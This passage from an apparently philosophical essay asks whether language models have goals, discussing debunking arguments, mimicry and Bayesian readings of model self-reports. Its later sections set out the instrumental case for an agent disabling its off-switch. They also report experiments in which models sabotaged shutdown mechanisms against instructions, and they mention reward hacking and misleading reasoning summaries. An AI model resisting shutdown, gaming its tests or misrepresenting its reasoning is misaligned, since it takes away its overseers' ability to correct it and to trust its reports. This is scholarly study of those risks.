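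Sometimes the extra demand is harder to justify. Balleine and colleagues looked for two processes that could explain why rats cut back on one action but not another. But when models failed to write better for a preferred prize, Zhou and Ackerman proposed treating the models as having no desires unless further evidence shows otherwise. Psychologists know far more about rats, which may justify some of this difference in treatment. But mixed results are common in animals too, and a fair comparison would treat such results the same way in animals and models.

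### Who has the better records

Requiring a documented selection history would put people at a disadvantage. Nobody recorded what each of the timetable collector's ancestors wanted, or how many children they had as a result. Biologists have to infer what selection favoured from fossils, genes, living people and comparisons with other species, and they can't rerun human evolution with one pressure removed. The developers of a language agent can keep the training data, every reward and checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. They could return to an early checkpoint, leave out one set of rewards and see whether a particular goal still appeared. Schulz and Scheuber make a similar point about experiments on trained machines, which researchers can copy exactly while recording every input.

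Even a complete training record wouldn't always show what training selected for. If an agent earned rewards whenever its code passed a set of tests, the record would fit both a goal of writing working code and a goal of passing the tests. The developers could distinguish the two by giving the agent a task where bad code passes, but they would then be relying on its present behaviour, not the record. The same difficulty arises for natural selection in the case of the creatures that climbed a hill to see red and so escaped their predators.

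Companies also keep much of this material private, so outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's full training data, rewards or earlier checkpoints. With many commercial models, they can't see all of the written reasoning either. Betley and colleagues usually had only summaries of the reasoning for such models. For Claude Opus 4.8, they could compare some summaries with the full reasoning about the bets, and the summaries made the model look more open about its bias than it was. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to show that a goal has a selection history, but gives them no reason to think it lacks one.

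Predicting harmful behaviour requires knowing what a system is disposed to do now, and knowing its proper functions is no substitute. Before letting an agent make payments, a bank needs to know whether the agent will keep trying after someone refuses permission. If it will, the money is at risk whether training selected that persistence or produced it as a byproduct. A chance duplicate of the agent would be just as dangerous, though an etiological theory would at first give its states no functions. Proper functions are an especially poor guide here because a component with the function of blocking unauthorised payments keeps that function even after it stops blocking them.

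## When a system's training is evidence about its goals

A training record can't settle what an agent is disposed to do, but it can change how much an observer can learn from the agent's behaviour. If a five-year-old says "I want to see the sea", she very probably does. A language model has learned from many sentences by people who wanted to see the sea, so it might well produce the same words even if nothing in it is organised around getting to the coast. Someone who believes the child and doubts the model isn't obviously being unfair. This is the best case for treating people and machines differently, and it doesn't depend on the claim that a goal consists partly in its history.

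### Four arguments from causal history

Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments of this kind etiological debunking arguments. A debunker starts with something a language model does that would normally suggest a mind, then cites a cause of that behaviour as a reason not to infer one. The cause may lie in how developers trained the model or in how the model works when it produces an output. The debunker may conclude either that a mental explanation is superfluous or that the cause rules one out, so there are four types of argument. Their examples concern consciousness, understanding, belief and pain, but each has a natural counterpart about goals.

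| Type | Example from Grzankowski and colleagues | A counterpart about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Training, superfluity | A model reports experiences because its training text describes them, so the reports don't show that it has any | A model says it wants to finish a task because people write such things, so there is no need to suppose that it does |
| Training, exclusion | Understanding comes only from learning to talk among other speakers, and the model learned by predicting words | A goal comes only from selection for bringing about an outcome, and nothing selected the model for that |
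| Mechanism, superfluity | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next word, so there is no need to suppose that it has beliefs | A model's plan is a series of predicted words, so there is no need to suppose that it has a goal |
| Mechanism, exclusion | Pain requires a body, and multiplying matrices doesn't involve one | Goals require a body to keep alive, and the model has none |

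An exclusion argument needs a claim about what is necessary for what. The claim that goals come only from selection is the constitutive use of history again, and Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that cognitive science is mature enough for anyone to be confident about such requirements. A superfluity argument needs less, because it allows that a goal could explain the behaviour. They set two conditions for it to work:

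1. **Competition.** Anyone who accepts the debunking explanation has to reject the mental one.
2. **Better explanation.** The debunking explanation is the better of the two, for instance because it assumes fewer things.

The objection that an AI system has no goals because it is "just multiplying matrices" assumes that a mechanical explanation of behavior rules out an explanation in terms of goals. Suppose a timetable collector sets her alarm for six because she wants first pick at a jumble sale. A complete account of her neurons would explain how her hand reached the clock, but few people would conclude that she didn't want first pick. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore ask debunkers who won't apply the same reasoning to people to explain why the two explanations conflict only in a machine.

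A model may learn to reason by learning to predict text, but it is less clear that it would acquire goals that way. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model may need to represent what each player is trying to do, but a commentator can do that without wanting either side to win.

Suppose the explanations do compete. The debunking one is simpler because it leaves out the goal, but simplicity favors it only if the two are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that "trained to predict text" fits any output after the fact, and so predicts almost nothing in advance. Saying that the collector's agent has the goal of ranking her timetables correctly predicts more. If one scan is too blurred to read, we should expect the agent to look for the missing times elsewhere or ask her for a better copy.

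A debunker might answer that the training does predict that the model will fail when somebody rewords the problem. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a further hypothesis, that the model relies on shallow patterns. Training on text is just as compatible with the model having learned something general. Their reply works against a debunker who cites only the fact that the model was trained on text. It is weaker when the training text contains the very behaviour in question, because the training then provides a specific explanation of that behaviour. Two recent arguments about consciousness rely on this kind of explanation.

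### Copied signals

In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA professed "a very deep fear of being turned off". In an essay that York University's news site YFile (2023) republished, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch use the case to introduce what they call the gaming problem. A system that can't feel anything may draw on human data to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it can, even if nobody intends to deceive them. When people say they are afraid, that is good evidence of fear, but the same words from LaMDA are very weak evidence because its training data was full of information about which descriptions of fear people believe.

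The same problem arises with nonverbal behaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face shows pain, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The robot registers pressure and maps it to an expression modelled on a typical human response. A crab has learned nothing from human data. If it shows many signs of pain together, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus that has become severe enough, Andrews and Birch think the best explanation is that it feels something. They distinguish the crab from the robot by what each could have copied, not by whether one has a nobler origin.

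Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain more precisely why copying matters. In the textbook version of their example, birds avoid toxic monarch butterflies and so also avoid viceroys, which have similar wings. The monarch's wing pattern indicates toxicity, but the viceroy has its pattern because of how birds react to the resemblance, so the pattern alone is no reason to think the viceroy is toxic. Mimicry in their sense always involves an audience that treats a visible feature as a sign of something else, and the mimic has the feature because of the audience's reaction.

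Their simplest artificial case is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. From a person, the word normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy produces it because the makers expected children to hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are a far more complicated case of the same thing, because pretraining reinforces a pattern of output only for matching human text. If the text had been different and the world the same, the model's outputs would have been different. If the world had been different and the text the same, they would not. The argument then runs:

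1. In cases of mimicry, a copied feature isn't normally enough to show that the mimic has whatever the feature indicates in the original.
2. Many AI systems have features that developers modelled on human signs of consciousness, for an audience that reads them as such.
3. So those features aren't enough to show that these systems are conscious.

A mimic may still be conscious, perhaps because consciousness was the easiest way to produce the appearance of it, but anyone who thinks so needs a further argument. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that the result is unequal treatment. They think it is reasonable to assume that an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets someone is conscious, but not to assume this of a robot that rolls off a factory floor and gives the same greeting. They stay neutral about Swampman because their claim is about what a system's history gives observers reason to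 believe, not about what a mind is.

### From consciousness to goals

Both arguments also apply easily to what a system reports about its goals. A chatbot's "I'd love to help you with that" is much like the toy's "hello," and the toy example is already about goals, since an intention to greet is a kind of goal.

They carry over much less well to what a system does. Schwitzgebel and Pober list "complex goal-seeking" among the signs of a sophisticated creature, meaning a pattern of behaviour that may or may not involve consciousness, and they don't insist that current AI systems lack it. Their argument blocks the inference from goal-seeking to consciousness, but gives no reason to doubt the goal-seeking. Someone who copies a locksmith well enough to open a dozen unfamiliar locks does open them, whereas a mime can copy a depressed person's walk without being depressed.

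Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, offers a reason for the difference. Some everyday psychological concepts are "deep", meaning that whether they apply depends on how a system is built. Others, including belief and desire, are "shallow" and depend on this much less. If desire is shallow, a system that reproduced enough of the pattern of a desire would have that desire. But on theories where wanting something requires a disposition to feel conscious pleasure, desire is as deep as consciousness, and the mimicry argument applies to it in full.

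The gaming problem can even presuppose a goal. Andrews and Birch suggest that a system that feels nothing might try to convince users that it does because its objective is to maximise user satisfaction and it has learned that people are more satisfied when they believe they have a sentient companion. Its complaints of misery would then be worthless as evidence of misery, but it would still be pursuing a goal, though not the one it professed. Shevlin similarly points out that people who say a model is merely playing a role usually assume that somebody is playing it. An actress whose character longs for Moscow in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* may have no wish to go there herself, but she presumably wants the play to go well. Calling a model's output role-play doesn't settle whether the model has any aim behind its role.

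### One rule and two verdicts

Some invented numbers show how the same rule can lead to different conclusions about a person and a machine. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, the chance that a speaker wants X is even. An ordinary person who wants X says so 90% of the time, and one who doesn't want it says so 5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person who says "I want X" really does:

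$$P(\text{wants X} \mid \text{says so}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

Now suppose the speaker is a language model. The 0.9 stays, but imitation would often produce the sentence anyway, so the 0.05 becomes 0.6:

$$P(\text{wants X} \mid \text{says so}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.60$$

The observer started with the same prior and used the same rule in both cases. The verdicts differ because a person who wants X is 18 times as likely to say the sentence as a person who doesn't, while a model that wants X is only 1.5 times as likely to say it as a model that doesn't.

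People lose credibility in the same way when something other than the truth explains their words. A job candidate who has practised saying that she always wanted to work in insurance would probably say it whether or not it was true, and so would an actress whose script contains the line.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
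| A friend at breakfast | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| A language model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| A rehearsed job candidate | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% |
| An actress speaking her lines | 1 | 1 | 50% |

An interviewer can discount the candidate's enthusiasm because her answer is rehearsed and still think she may want the job badly. Likewise, doubts about a model's reports make them poor evidence of its goals without showing that it has none. The actress's lines don't change the probability that she means them, and nothing here pushes that probability below even odds for any speaker.

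A critic could still apply a double standard when choosing the starting probability. Suppose the critic gives machines a 1% chance of wanting anything because they only learned to imitate text, and then uses the figure of 0.6 for the same reason. The model's report would raise the probability to about 1.5%. But the critic has counted the imitation training twice, first to make a goal unlikely and then to discount the evidence for it. A lower starting probability for machines needs a separate reason, such as a record of similar systems turning out not to pursue anything.

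An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by asking a model about its goals ten times and counting each answer as separate evidence. If the first answer came from imitation, the others probably did too.

### Getting past obstacles

Suppose a model says it wants a file, then runs into a broken link, a mislabelled folder and a full disk, and gets the file anyway. Say the chance of this is 0.8 if the model has the goal and 0.1 if it has only picked up the way people talk about goals. If the probability that it has the goal was 60% beforehand, it is now 92%. Copied talk is a poor explanation because a model could say the right things and still fail to get the file. The job candidate can similarly become more credible by taking an evening course in insurance after two rejections.

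The 0.1 also depends on the training. If the model had seen thousands of worked solutions to the same three problems, the figure might have to be 0.5, and the probability would reach only 71%. Obstacles are therefore most informative when the solution is unfamiliar. The locked door that Arghal and colleagues put in their model's way was an imperfect test, because keys and doors are a standard puzzle in games. When the key was there but useless, the model's individual moves were slightly more accurate than in a control without a key (76.0% against 74.3%), yet it reached its goal less often. Going after a useless key looks more like a habit of puzzle-solving than pursuit of the goal, and both may have contributed to the model's success with the door.

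Butlin's *The Agency in Language Agents* addresses this suspicion. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model. Butlin's test, according to Sorbonne Université's slides, is again whether a system can learn to do one thing for the sake of another, and a single lucky change doesn't count.

The slides describe Butlin's verdicts on four kinds of system. A chatbot without fine-tuning is a borderline case whose status depends on how systematically it can learn within a conversation. A chatbot fine-tuned on human feedback qualifies with a reservation, because training gives it a reason to choose a word for the sake of the whole response but usually not to choose a response for the sake of the whole conversation. The characters in the simulated town qualify because their memories, reflections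 and lists of goals let them learn what works. Reflexion, a type of agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones, is the clearest case because its designers built it to find and use information about what serves its goal.

Training can be evidence for goals as well as against them. If developers rewarded a model for finishing long tasks, an observer has a reason to think, even before seeing it act, that it more likely than not has goals. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly say that rewards for correct answers or successful action make a model less of a pure mimic, although they think today's models still depend mainly on patterns from pretraining. If engineers could train a model mostly through direct interaction with the world, the mimicry argument would no longer apply to it.

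Butlin also requires that an agent with desires use its goals in practical reasoning, and it is less clear that language agents do this. The slides leave open whether training has given models the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that help to achieve it. A model that merely imitates people with goals might give many of the same answers. Testing models on obstacles that people have never written about would help to distinguish the two, as would examining what happens inside the model.

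### Whether AI lacks a survival instinct

History can also be evidence about which goals a system has. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used it this way in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Natural selection combined the two in our ancestors, they wrote, but artificial intelligence never had to evolve, so it didn't develop a survival instinct.

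LeCun and Zador don't apply a double standard, because they use the same rule to explain why people have a survival instinct and why machines don't. They also don't deny that machines can have goals. Their argument gives a good reason to doubt LaMDA's plea, since a great deal in the model's training would lead it to produce sentences about being afraid, without anything resembling the process that made animals afraid of dying.

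But a system can protect itself without any such instinct. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces the usual argument for this to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who held that self-preservation is useful for many final goals. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a long report, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 points. If it disables the switch, it loses 0.02 points for the time spent and can expect 0.98. Disabling the switch is the better choice, even though the agent would lose only the report by being switched off.

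If the developers deduct 0.2 points for tampering, however, the agent can expect only 0.78 points if it disables the switch, and it does better to leave the switch alone. If the report takes two seconds and nobody could reach the switch in time, the agent has no reason to tamper. And an agent that doesn't plan ahead won't notice any advantage in disabling the switch. So the reply shows how self-preservation could arise without evolution, but not that every capable system will have it.

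Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose goals come from outside, through design, training and deployment. On Fourie's account, this doesn't make them any safer, because a goal that takes a long time to achieve requires certain conditions, whoever chose it. Fourie also allows that similar behaviour could arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the surroundings combine in the wrong way. One possible cause is the training text. The people who wrote it did evolve, and they wrote a great deal about wanting to stay alive, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that seeks a key it has no use for might also protect itself when this serves no purpose.

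Fourie described the empirical evidence on instrumental goals as limited, but some experiments from 2025 are relevant. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task, even when instructed not to interfere. In some conditions the sabotage rate reached 97%. These results count against any confident prediction that systems that never evolved will let people switch them off.

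Resistance to shutdown is weaker evidence of a desire to survive. The rate of resistance changed with the wording of the instructions. In the same year, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Confusion about which instruction mattered more would explain this, and so would a goal of finishing the task, if the clearer prompt changed what the model was trying to do. Schlatter and colleagues also found that resistance depended on how strongly a prompt evoked self-preservation, which would fit a pattern copied from human writing.

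An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by telling the model that another system will finish the task if it shuts down. A model that resists shutdown only to finish the task would then have no reason to resist. If it still resisted, the experimenter could remove every phrase that suggests a threat to its existence. If the resistance then stopped, the model had probably copied it from its training data. Continued resistance would be much harder to reconcile with LeCun and Zador's prediction.
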